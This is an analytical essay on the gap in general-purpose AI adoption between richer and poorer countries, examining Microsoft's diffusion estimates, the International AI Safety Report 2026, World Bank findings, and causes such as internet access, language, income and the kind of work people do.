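# The gap in AI use between high-income countries and the Global South

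## What the adoption divide is

The adoption divide is the difference between richer and poorer countries in their use of general-purpose AI. General-purpose AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, can write, translate, program and answer questions, unlike software built for a single job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that adoption exceeds 50% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates but is below 10% in many lower-income economies.

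The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired it, and over 100 experts contributed. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, gave technical feedback. The series goes back to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the UK government commissioned the report, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. The report is written for policymakers but recommends no policies. It summarises existing research, so its adoption finding is only as reliable as Microsoft's estimates, which are drawn largely from the activity of Windows users.

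Bengio and colleagues word the finding in two slightly different ways. In their section on labour markets, they apply the low figure to "many lower-income economies". In the list of developments near the front, they apply it to "much of Africa, Asia, and Latin America", qualified by "likely", and give the high figure as a share of the population, although the underlying map shows shares of the working-age population. The labour-market wording is safer to quote. Both versions also compare extremes, since the Emirates and Singapore are outliers even among rich countries. Most rich countries fell between 25% and 45% in *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which set out Microsoft's measure.

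Beyond differences in adoption rates, Bengio and colleagues expect high-income countries, with their skilled workforces and strong digital infrastructure, to capture AI's benefits faster than low-income ones. They cite one estimate that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries. They also say that uneven capacity to govern AI is harder for countries to address without strong international coordination, but they do not link this problem to adoption rates.

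The paper reports that AI models perform worse in low-resource languages, meaning languages with little digital text to train on. In one study it cites, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the US and 12% of those about Ethiopia. These findings concern how well the models work, and the paper's passage on adoption does not mention language. The paper comes closest to linking language and adoption when it discusses open-weight models, which anyone can download. It says developers can adapt these models to minority languages and so let more people use AI. Whether poor performance keeps people from using AI is a separate empirical question.

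### Who counts as an adopter

Bengio and colleagues define adoption in their glossary as the moment when individuals or organisations "start using a new technology". Adoption percentages, however, measure the share of people who used AI during a given period. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) calls this "diffusion" and counts anyone who used a generative AI product in the half-year. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped using AI has therefore adopted it under the glossary's definition but doesn't count towards the 2026 rate. The share in a given period is the useful meaning for comparing countries.

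Adoption rates also depend on whether they count people or firms. Misra and colleagues cite surveys in which 78% of organisations used AI in 2024, and estimate that 15% of the world's working-age population uses it. Both figures can be right, because a company with ten thousand employees counts as an adopter if one team uses a chatbot. Conversely, an employee who uses ChatGPT without telling anyone raises the rate for people but not the rate for firms.

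Rates for people and rates for firms are easy to mix up. Right after the country rates, Bengio and colleagues give rates for sectors of the US economy, from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The first edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gives nearly the same figures as shares of businesses, so comparing 1.4% with a national rate means comparing firms with people. Even rates for people can differ a lot. By mid-2025, 46% of US workers used general-purpose AI according to one source in the 2026 edition, while Misra and colleagues put the US at 26.3% of everyone aged 15 to 64. These two figures cover different populations and were produced with different methods.

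People usually quote the adoption divide as a gap in the share of individuals who use AI. That measure would miss nearly all government use. For example, a ministry that used AI to process benefit claims could affect millions of people who have never opened a chatbot.

### Using AI and building it

The term "AI divide" often also refers to the R&D divide, which is the concentration of AI research, chips, data centres and leading models in a few countries. Most poor countries are behind on both adoption and R&D, but many countries are behind on only one.

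Norway uses AI widely but builds little of it. Microsoft put its adoption at 46.4% in the second half of 2025, among the highest rates anywhere, yet the long table of example systems in the 2026 safety report, which includes GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, has no Norwegian entry. The United States produced 64.5% of the "notable" AI models of 2024, a label that the research organisation Epoch AI gives to models with, for example, record test scores or very high training costs. But it ranked only 21st for adoption in Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026), at 31.3%, just behind Hungary and Taiwan. That rate is middling for a rich country but about twice the average for the Global South.

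The R&D divide follows income only loosely. China, a middle-income country, produced 24.2% of 2024's notable models, while all countries other than China and the United States, including nearly all of Europe, produced about a ninth. The World Bank counts only two other middle-income countries that create notable models, India and Argentina, and they produce very few.

Distinguishing these gaps matters because they call for different remedies. The World Bank argues that most developing countries may not need to build foundational models and can adapt existing open ones. If that is right, a country could close much of its adoption gap without narrowing its R&D gap. But the two gaps are related. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out that models from a few countries tend to miss features of non-Western languages, so who builds AI has some effect on who finds it useful.

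That 2025 edition listed the "Global AI R&D divide" as one of six systemic risks, alongside labour market effects, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. It warned that poorer countries could come to depend on a few countries and companies, mainly because computing power is expensive. The 2026 edition drops that section and covers only labour market impacts and risks to human autonomy as systemic risks. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a UN scientific panel that looks at broader concerns. They give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics the earlier edition covered, but do not mention the R&D divide there. The new edition keeps a chart of notable models by country, but uses it to support the point that many applications depend on a small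 number of models.

In 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* had little adoption data from outside the US. It warned that AI would probably worsen global inequality if high-income countries were its main adopters. The 2026 edition included a world map of adoption rates. Both editions cover the adoption divide under labour markets rather than in a section of its own.

### Access and use

An adoption rate is the share of people who use AI, regardless of how much they use it, so a student who asks a chatbot for help with homework counts the same as a programmer who works with one all day.

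Internet researchers faced this problem decades ago, and their terms also work well for AI. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) summarises their work. In the late 1990s, scholars began to write about "digital divides", at first meaning differences in who had a computer and a connection. Later they found that people who were already online still differed in how often they used the internet, what for and how skilfully. They called this the second-level divide, and some added a third level for differences in the resulting benefits and harms. For AI, two terms are enough. The access divide is the difference in who can and does use AI at all, and it is the only one that adoption rates measure. The use divide is the difference in what users do with AI and gain from it.

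The access divide includes both people who cannot use AI and people who can but don't. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 27% in low-income countries. For most people in the poorest countries, the first barrier to using AI is therefore the older digital divide in internet use.

The use divide may look different for AI than it did for the internet. In early internet studies, more educated people used the internet more for finding information, email and news, while less educated people spent more of their time on social media. Daepp and Slaughter sampled 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024, and classified each by purpose. People in poorer countries used the chatbot more for schooling (a rank correlation of −0.64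 with income per head), while leisure use rose with income (0.69).

On this evidence, AI users in poor countries are, if anything, more studious than those in rich countries. This does not show that they gain more from AI. The sample covers one product in 2024 and excludes anyone with fewer than five conversations. Where few people are online, such early users are probably unusually educated. Homework help may also teach little. But the result does count against assuming that the use divide simply repeats the access divide.

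### Where the country labels break down

"Global North" and "Global South" are loose names for mostly richer and mostly poorer countries, while "high-income" is a World Bank category with a numerical threshold. Writers on the adoption divide use these terms interchangeably, which causes no problems for most countries but does for the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China.

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are high-income countries, but they also belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, and by that test they are part of the Global South. The Emirates had the world's highest adoption rate in early 2026, at 70.1%, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). That is what one would expect of a rich economy, but it is a surprising success if the Emirates are counted as part of the Global South. China is a middle-income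 country, yet it leads most high-income countries in building AI.

Microsoft reports average AI use for the Global North and the Global South, so its results depend on which countries it puts in each group. Its figures imply that it counts China in the South. For the second half of 2025, it reported 24.7% for the North, 14.1% for the South and 16.3% for the world. If the world figure is an average weighted by working-age population, the North's share of that population is (16.3 − 14.1) ÷ (24.7 − 14.1), or about a fifth. China alone has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so counting it in the North would leave almost no room for the US, Europe and Japan.

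When the Global South includes China, China makes up nearly a quarter of its working-age population. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft's data on China are incomplete, so a good part of the "Global South" average depends on an uncertain estimate for one country.

The Emirates and Singapore have very high rates of AI use, but counting them in the South has little effect on the averages because together they have only about 13 million working-age people. Moving both to the North would widen the gap of more than ten percentage points by roughly half a point.

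Grouping countries by income avoids some of this trouble, though adoption rates overlap between groups under any classification. In the mid-2025 ranking by Misra and colleagues, Jordan, a middle-income country, had an adoption rate of 25.4%, less than a percentage point below that of the United States.

### Why a gap in use counts as a risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The adoption divide has no attacker, and it could grow even if every chatbot worked exactly as its developer intended. It belongs with the systemic risks, which they define as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. (The EU's AI Act uses the same term for something else, the danger of large-scale harm from particular models.)

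The harm they have in mind comes about through ordinary business decisions. Suppose a firm in a rich country finds it cheaper to automate customer service than to pay for a call centre abroad. The firm has done nothing wrong and its software works, but workers in a poorer country lose their jobs to a technology that they may never have used. Multiply that across an economy, add faster growth where adoption is high, and countries could drift apart without anyone having chosen it. The general premise is an old one. As Rebeca Grynspan writes in the foreword to UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025), a UN study of technology and development, progress drives growth but does not by itself ensure that incomes are shared fairly. Dennis and Manning, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, similarly warn that AI's benefits may not spread widely by default.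 (Manning also helped to write the 2026 safety report, so this is not fully independent support.)

All of this assumes that unequal use leads to unequal gains, which is open to dispute. If countries that adopt AI late lose little by waiting, and perhaps get cheaper and better systems when they start, the divide is mostly a delay. It is a serious risk only if early users gain a lead that latecomers cannot easily close.

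## How large the gap is and whether it is growing

Microsoft estimates that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2% of those in the Global South used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The gap in percentage points has widened in every edition of the estimates since early 2025, but the ratio has hardly changed. People in the North were 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start of the series and 1.78 times as likely at the end.

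| Period | North | South | World | Gap (points) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The first three rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft released the next edition on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The last row comes from a 28 September report on the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

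Press reports agree on these averages but not on the figure for the United Arab Emirates. RYT9 gives 73.3%, while IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1%, the same as the previous quarter. The higher figure is probably right, because *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) describes the Emirates as pulling further ahead of Singapore, which stood at 64.3%. The Emirates led by 6.7 points the previous quarter, and that lead would have grown to 9.0 points at 73.3% but shrunk to 5.8 at 70.1%.

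### From Windows logs to AI user share

Microsoft can see which Windows users visit AI sites, and it estimates everyone else's use from there. Misra and colleagues start from this formula:

AI user share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor)

For the first term, they take diagnostic logs, mostly from Windows PCs and tablets, and look for visits to 19 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Russia's GigaChat. They drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month, since people who rarely use the machine would pull the AI share down. Many users also refuse to send diagnostic data, particularly in parts of Europe. Where a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Misra and colleagues blend its result with the global one:

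adjusted share = r × (country's share) + (1 − r) × (global share), where r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate

If 40% of the observed users in a country use AI, compared with 20% worldwide, and the country's opt-in rate is half the average, its adjusted estimate is 30%. This adjustment pulls high-adoption European countries towards the worldwide average, so it probably slightly understates AI use in the North.

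The second term needs a count of devices. Misra and colleagues divide the number of active Windows devices in a country by Windows' share of the PC and tablet market, which they take from the analytics firm StatCounter. That gives an estimate of all such devices, including Apple's. They divide again by the number of people aged 15 to 64, then rescale the result:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

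The country with the fewest devices per person therefore gets 0.1 rather than zero. Misra and colleagues added this floor because they thought the poorest countries would otherwise get unrealistically low estimates.

For phones, they multiply the desktop result by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. If that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead. They then add the desktop and mobile shares and subtract their product, so that people who use both aren't counted twice.

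In an imaginary country where 20% of Windows users use AI and the device factor is 0.28, the desktop share is 5.6%. If mobile traffic is 1.5 times desktop traffic, the mobile share is 8.4%. The overlap, meaning people who use AI on both, is 5.6% of 8.4%, or about 0.5%. Subtracting it from the sum of the two shares gives an AI user share of 13.5%. More than half of that comes from phone use that Microsoft never observed. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is probably too small, because people who use AI on a computer are more likely than others to use it on a phone.

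Microsoft's quarterly report describes the measure as adjusted for internet penetration, but the published formula does not include this adjustment. Internet access affects the result only indirectly, through the number of devices and the traffic ratio.

### Is the gap growing?

In early 2026 Microsoft wrote that AI adoption in the North was growing "more than twice as fast" as in the South. This compared gains in percentage points, which were 2.8 in the North and 1.3 in the South. Growth relative to each starting level was much closer, at 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the following quarter the North gained 1.3 points, less than twice the South's 0.8, and the South grew slightly faster relative to its starting level (5.2% against 4.7%).

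The point gap measures how many more people out of every hundred use AI in the North than in the South, which matters for judging who is gaining from it now. The ratio is better for judging whether the South is catching up, though it can overstate progress in countries that start from almost nothing. The share of people using AI in Laos grew by 31% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, one of the fastest rates in the world, but from a base of 6% this was a gain of less than two points, while the Emirates gained six points in a single period.

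The gap in percentage points would also widen if the South were simply adopting AI later. New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. Suppose two groups follow the same curve a fixed number of years apart, and everyone eventually adopts. When the leader is at 10%, the follower might be at 4%. When the leader reaches 50%, the follower is at 25%, and when the leader reaches 90%, the follower is at 75%. The gap grows from 6 points to 25 and then shrinks to 15, even though the follower is always the same number of years behind. If the curve is symmetrical, the gap peaks when the two groups' shares add up to the ceiling, the share at which adoption levels off. The shares for the North and South now add up to 45%, so if the ceiling is near 100%, the gap is still far from its peak.

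If the South were following the same adoption curve as the North, only later, the ratio of Northern to Southern use should fall throughout, but it has not. On a curve with a ceiling of 100%, the South would have risen from 13.1% to about 17.0% while the North rose from 22.9% to 28.8%, but it reached only 16.2%. Delay therefore accounts for about 2.0 of the 2.8 percentage points by which the gap widened, or only about 1.3 points if the ceiling is 60%. The remainder is small enough that errors in Microsoft's estimates could explain it, but on these figures the South is falling behind slightly faster than delay alone would cause.

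### How many years behind is the South?

If the North had always grown at its recent pace, it would have passed the South's current level of 16.2% about 2.4 years before the South did. The North gained 5.9 points in the 13 and a half months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last. The 2.4-year estimate takes some guesswork because Microsoft has published no Northern average from before 2025.

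The North almost certainly grew faster at first, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. If generative AI use in the North was close to zero then and rose in a straight line to 22.9% by spring 2025, it passed 16.2% in the summer of 2024, which puts the South about 1.8 years behind. So "roughly two years" is a fair summary if Microsoft's levels are about right.

At its recent pace of 2.8 points a year, the South would need four and a half years to reach the North's current level, rather than two. AI use in both groups is now growing at about half its average pace since ChatGPT's launch, and the South is passing through the mid-teens far more slowly than the North probably did. The South seems to be on a flatter curve, perhaps with a lower ceiling, rather than following the North's curve with a delay. Misra and colleagues saw signs of levelling off among rich countries, although the Emirates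 and Singapore show that a country can go much higher.

AI use is also growing unevenly within the Global South. Microsoft reports that 12 of the 15 economies with the fastest proportional growth between the first half of 2025 and early 2026 are in Asia. These include Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia, as well as rich South Korea and Japan. None of the 15 is in sub-Saharan Africa.

### How far to trust the estimates

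The weakest part of the measure is its treatment of people who have only a phone. Misra and colleagues assume that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as overall web traffic, and that phone users resemble computer users. In a poor country, people who own a computer are likely to be richer and better educated than those who own only a phone, so this could overstate AI use. The measure could also understate it, because Windows logs don't record conversations with Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp or the use of what the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls "small AI", low-cost tools that can work through text messages and voice calls on basic phones. It is hard to say which error is larger.

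The figures for the poorest countries are probably too high. Only 111 of the 147 economies have their own estimates, and the other 36 get an average for their region. Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, has the same 8.7% as Ghana, Mali, Niger and several others. Burundi gets the East African average of 6.4%. So few Burundians are online that this would mean an implausible 55% of the country's internet users use AI, compared with 45% in France. The floor of 0.1 in the device factor also raises the poorest countries' figures, so the true ratio between the richest and poorest countries is probably larger than in Microsoft's data.

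Misra and colleagues also have limited data for Russia and Iran. They put Russia at 7.6%, half Albania's rate, although Russia has popular chatbots of its own. Microsoft lists both Russia and Iran among the 15 countries where AI use is growing fastest, but those growth rates deserve little weight.

The share of people who use AI also doesn't show how much each person uses it. If users in the North use it more often than users in the South, the gap in total use is larger than the gap in user share.

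Estimates of AI use can differ greatly. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) contrasts that figure, the share of online adults in Kenya who said they had used an AI tool in the past month, with another report's 8.7%. Part of the difference is that the 97.5% covers only internet users. The estimates by Misra and colleagues imply that about 36% of Kenyans are online, so 97.5% of internet users would be about 35% of the population, still four times the other figure. Some of the remaining difference may arise because online surveys tend to attract keen internet users, and some may be phone use missing from the Microsoft data behind the 8.7%.

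Microsoft also has a commercial interest in finding that countries need more digital infrastructure, because it sells AI products and cloud computing. It has published its method and country estimates, but outsiders cannot check the Windows logs. Misra and colleagues point out that their five leading countries all appear in the top 20 of other indices, and that people in countries such as Nepal and Pakistan search for ChatGPT unusually often. These comparisons support the rough ranking of countries but not the estimated levels of use. The safety report's country map rests largely on the same data, so it is not independent evidence.

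### What China does to the average

China could change estimates of the gap more than any other country. Misra and colleagues put AI use there at 15.4% in their country table, but their chart of recent months shows it rising from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025. They estimate that China has over 195 million users. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than two and a half times as many.

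If 195 million people are 20% of China's working-age population, that population is about 975 million. The official count of users would then equal 53% of it. If a fifth of those users were children or over 64, the remaining users would make up about 42% of the working-age population. China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age population, so replacing its 15.4% rate with 42% to 53% would raise the Southern average for early 2025 from 13.1% to between 19% and 22%. The gap with the North would shrink from 9.8 points to between one and four.

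Comparing a Chinese survey with Windows logs for everyone else would overstate the correction, because surveys usually find more users. US surveys have also found much higher rates than Microsoft does. Leaving China out is safer. The rest of the South then averages about 12.4% for early 2025, 10.5 points below the North. The usual claim about the Global South as a whole still depends on the figure for China.

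### What other companies' data show

Anthropic's AI Usage Index (AUI) divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means use in proportion to that population. In Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025, Israel scored 7.0, Singapore 4.6 and the United States 3.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore's score was about 17 times India's, but Microsoft's estimates for mid-2025 put Singapore about four times ahead. The AUI counts use rather than users, so a programmer who works with Claude all day raises it far more than an occasional user does. Claude is also unusually popular with programmers, which probably exaggerates the gap between countries with large software industries and the rest.

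OpenAI's data suggest a different trend. Its September 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT reported that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. This is proportional growth from a low base, so the gap in percentage points could still be widening, but the finding is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's steady ratio. OpenAI's data cover users on phones as well as computers, and if most new users in poor countries are on phones, Microsoft's method would be slow to detect them.

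The World Bank estimates from web traffic that about 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT in 2025, compared with around 5% in middle-income countries and under 1% in low-income ones. Because far fewer people are online in low-income countries, the share of the whole population using ChatGPT is more than 80 times higher in high-income countries than in low-income ones. The middle-income figure understates overall AI use because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Traffic data can also be unreliable for small countries. An earlier World Bank ranking put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, which Misra and colleagues attribute to a few heavy users or to the difficulty of measuring traffic in tiny populations. The low-income estimates are still useful, because an average for the Global South mostly reflects middle-income countries such as China, India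 and Brazil.

### Faster than steam, electricity or the internet

The World Bank is more hopeful about how quickly AI is spreading. It says the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

Middle-income countries produced half the AI traffic but have about three quarters of the world's people. High-income countries have about a sixth of the world's people. If they produced nearly all the other half of the traffic, their traffic per person was about four and a half times that of middle-income countries. Leaving China out of the middle-income group lowers the ratio to about three and a half.

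The historical comparison is also a little unfair to the older technologies, because ChatGPT spread over an existing internet, while steam engines had to be shipped across oceans and electricity needed wires. The 20-year wait for the internet has not ended for people without a connection. The World Bank's claim about low-income countries is based on traffic from middle-income ones. That traffic does show that AI reached many people in countries like India and Brazil almost as soon as it reached anyone, which was not true of any earlier technology on this scale.

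AI has also spread quickly but unevenly among firms. The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in one chart that AI adoption among firms in developing countries has surged to match the US rate. It also finds that developing countries still lag in adopting AI. These findings can both be true because the safety report shows low rates of AI use among US businesses, so firms can match the US rate without using AI widely.

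The World Bank also finds wider gaps for more complex kinds of AI adoption, and between small and large firms. In a count of adopters, a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has built AI into its lending decisions. The catch-up in firm adoption is therefore probably real for simple uses, while more complex uses remain concentrated in richer countries and larger firms.

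## Why people in poorer countries use AI less

Fewer people in poorer countries have internet access, which accounts for roughly half of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South, measured as a ratio. Other likely causes are language, income, skills and the kind of work people do. Countries where few people are online usually also have low incomes and weak schools, so any split between these causes is approximate.

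### Internet and electricity

Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the Global North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. For electricity, the figures are 98.1% and 88.9%. Dividing AI use in the first quarter of 2026 by internet access gives a rough rate among people who are online:

North: 27.5 ÷ 90.1 = 30.5%

South: 15.4 ÷ 65.7 = 23.4%

Working-age people in the North are 1.79 times as likely to use AI as those in the South. They are 1.37 times as likely to be online, and those online are 1.30 times as likely to use AI. These two factors multiply to 1.79 and are nearly equal, so each accounts for about half of the ratio gap. In percentage points, the gap is 12.1 among everyone of working age and 7.1 among internet users, which is about two-fifths smaller. Electricity is not counted separately because most people without power are already counted as offline.

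This calculation assumes that people who are offline would use AI as much as their connected neighbours if they got a connection. They probably wouldn't, because they tend to be poorer and less educated. On the other hand, the calculation treats all connections as equal. According to the World Bank, internet speeds are below 25 megabits per second in low-income and lower-middle-income countries and above 300 in high-income ones. A basic fixed broadband plan costs 29% of average monthly income in low-income countries. The calculation is also somewhat circular, because Microsoft estimates AI use partly from device counts and web traffic.

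In the poorest countries, connectivity explains less of the gap than all other factors combined. The World Bank estimates from web traffic that internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries. People in high-income countries are only about 3.4 times as likely to have internet access. The estimate of 36 would have to be ten times too high for connectivity to matter as much as the other factors.

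The World Bank estimates that about 3.1 billion of the 3.4 billion people without mobile internet live in areas with mobile broadband coverage. Many of them cannot afford a device or a data plan. A typical smartphone costs about 60% of a month's income in low-income countries and 4% in high-income ones.

Governments can lower some of these costs. When Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on mobile handsets, purchases more than tripled and phone penetration rose by 50–70%. India opened its telecoms sector to full foreign ownership, and the resulting competition rapidly increased internet use. The World Bank cites both as successes, but neither case shows how many of the new users went on to use AI.

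### Language

AI models do worse in low-resource languages, which gives people who speak them less reason to use AI. English accounts for about 43% of web pages, according to the World Bank. Swedish and Finnish also count as high-resource languages, but Hausa does not, even though it has 94 million speakers in Nigeria. In tests that the World Bank cites, models scored about 45 percentage points lower in 16 African languages than in English and French. Those tests used older models, and newer ones do better in some neglected languages, including the 13 official languages of Mali.

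Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tested whether a country's dominant language affects AI adoption. They compared Microsoft's estimates of the share of people who use AI across 147 countries. In 2025 the share was 9.9% in countries where the dominant language is low-resource and 21.3% elsewhere. Because many low-resource-language countries are also poor, Misra and colleagues adjusted for GDP per head, electricity, internet access and age structure, and gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones. The remaining gap was 2.1 percentage points. They estimate that about 12.1% of people in low-resource-language countries would use AI without the language disadvantage, instead of 10.0%.

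The claim that language lowers AI use by about 20% comes from dividing 2.1 by 10.0. The 2.1 points are slightly less than a fifth of the raw gap of 11.4 points between the two groups, so most of that gap is associated with income, infrastructure and age.

I would not lean heavily on the exact figure.

The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall runs from 4% to 38%. Misra and colleagues' four versions of the estimate range from 1.7 to 2.3 points, and two of their confidence intervals include zero. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of only about 21 countries. The controls also leave out literacy and schooling, and low literacy or limited schooling could reduce AI use in the same places. Misra and colleagues call language a "significant, independent barrier", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

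The classification of countries is also doubtful. Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language, although most people there speak other languages at home. Benin is classed as high-resource and Côte d'Ivoire as low-resource, although French is official in both. Such errors usually make a real difference look smaller, so the true effect of language could be larger than 2.1 points. Microsoft's regional averages, used for 36 countries, have a similar effect because they give neighbours with different languages the same rate.

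It is unclear whether the language gap is widening or narrowing. The estimate for 2024 was 1.2 points, but when Misra and colleagues directly tested the change between the two years, they found a change of only 0.08 points, with an interval from −1.21 to 2.00. That interval includes changes almost as large as the gap itself, so one more year of data could change this conclusion.

### South Korea and Japan

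If poor language support holds back AI use, use should rise when models improve in a language. Microsoft argues this happened in South Korea and Japan. South Korean adoption rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. It rose by another 6.4 points in early 2026, to 37.1%, the largest gain among the 25 leading countries. Japan gained 3.4 points that quarter. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English narrowed from 20 points to 9. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English.

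The timing fits, but it does not show that language was the cause. GPT-5 was better than earlier models at most things, in every language. Japan's gain was also not unusual. In the same quarter, France gained 3.8 points and the United Kingdom 3.3, even though models were already fluent in French and English, though Japan started from a lower level. Microsoft itself mentions Japan's national policies and more varied AI industry as other possible reasons. South Korea's jump is harder to explain without language, but it is only one country.

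Both countries are rich and almost everyone there is online, so new internet connections are unlikely to have caused the rise. But this also limits how far the findings apply to poorer countries. Improving AI's Korean may have been enough to raise use among people who already had smartphones, fast internet and a good education, while improving its Hausa might do much less in a village without reliable power.

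### Income and skills

In Microsoft's data, AI use falls more steeply with income in countries where GDP per head is below about $20,000. Income probably affects AI use mainly indirectly, by paying for phones, mobile data and schools. Countries below that level tend to have several shortages at once, so the correlation cannot show which matters most.

Subscription prices are probably not the main reason some people don't use chatbots at all. ChatGPT has had a free version since its launch, yet the 36-fold difference among internet users remains. A free plan still requires a device and data. Subscription prices may matter more for the use divide, since paying customers usually get better models and higher limits. They can also hold back small firms that build on foreign models, and the World Bank reports that some of these firms struggle to get the foreign currency or credit cards they need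 to pay.

Digital skills may explain some of the remaining gap. Microsoft gives digital skills rates of 70.1% for the North and 48.2% for the South. If these are shares of the population, as its chart suggests, then about 39% of people with digital skills in the North use AI, compared with 32% in the South, a ratio of 1.23. But the source Microsoft cites measures skills among internet users. If the rates are shares of internet users, the results become about 44% and 49%, and skilled people in the South use AI more than those in the North. I doubt that second result, but the data aren't enough to show which reading is correct.

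Literacy matters too. The World Bank estimates that 89% of ten-year-olds in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read and understand a simple text, and a written chatbot is of little use to someone who cannot read. Training may help people who can read. Early evidence suggests that teachers in Sierra Leone are more likely to use AI tools after guidance on how to fit them into their work.

### The kind of work people do

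A farmer or market trader has less use for a program that drafts emails than an accountant does. Economists measure this with exposure, the share of jobs or tasks that AI could perform or assist. The World Bank estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries.

Lower exposure explains only part of the gap in use. The World Bank finds that exposure is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, while ChatGPT use among internet users is 36 times as high. Even if use rose in proportion to exposure, a twelvefold difference would remain unexplained.

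That calculation has errors in both directions. Exposure measures often rely on task lists from richer countries, such as the United States and Poland. A clerk in Malawi may spend more of the day on paper files than these lists indicate, which would make true exposure lower than measured. But internet users in poor countries are more likely than other people there to work in offices, so exposure among internet users probably differs by less than a factor of three. A lot of AI use is also unrelated to jobs, as Daepp and Slaughter's finding on schoolwork shows.

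### Why firms hold back

The World Bank surveyed firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and asked those that did not use AI for their main reason. The most common answers were lack of knowledge and high cost. Firms that already used AI gave the same two reasons for not using it more. On average, about 20% of firms in the six countries had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States.

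More than three-quarters of these firms already use messaging apps and standard office software, so a lack of technology is not their main problem. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use AI in some form, mostly through chatbots on phones. But the survey covers only formal firms with at least five employees. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed, and their obstacles may be quite different.

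People who cite "lack of knowledge" may also be politely saying that AI doesn't seem useful. Experiments are better evidence, and they suggest that information does matter. In a global programme for start-ups, workshops on how other firms organised their work around AI led participants to find 44% more uses for it, and their revenue rose to 1.9 times that of the comparison group. Start-ups that join such programmes are unusually keen to grow, so the effect on an ordinary shop would probably be smaller.

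In a trial in Kenya, small business owners received an AI adviser built on GPT-4. According to the World Bank, it improved results at businesses that were already doing well but worsened them at weaker ones, whose owners were less able to pick out and apply the good advice.

Some firms also have good reasons to wait before adopting AI. Automated checkouts can save shops money in rich countries, where cashiers are expensive, but where wages are low, the sensors and software cost more than the staff. Governments that subsidised automation in these cases could destroy jobs for little gain.

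### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank recommends that developing countries first adopt existing AI tools, then adapt them to local needs, and only later, if at all, build leading models of their own. Each step needs more money, skills and infrastructure than the one before. The steps don't have to follow this order strictly, because adapting tools can increase adoption by making them cheaper or available in more languages.

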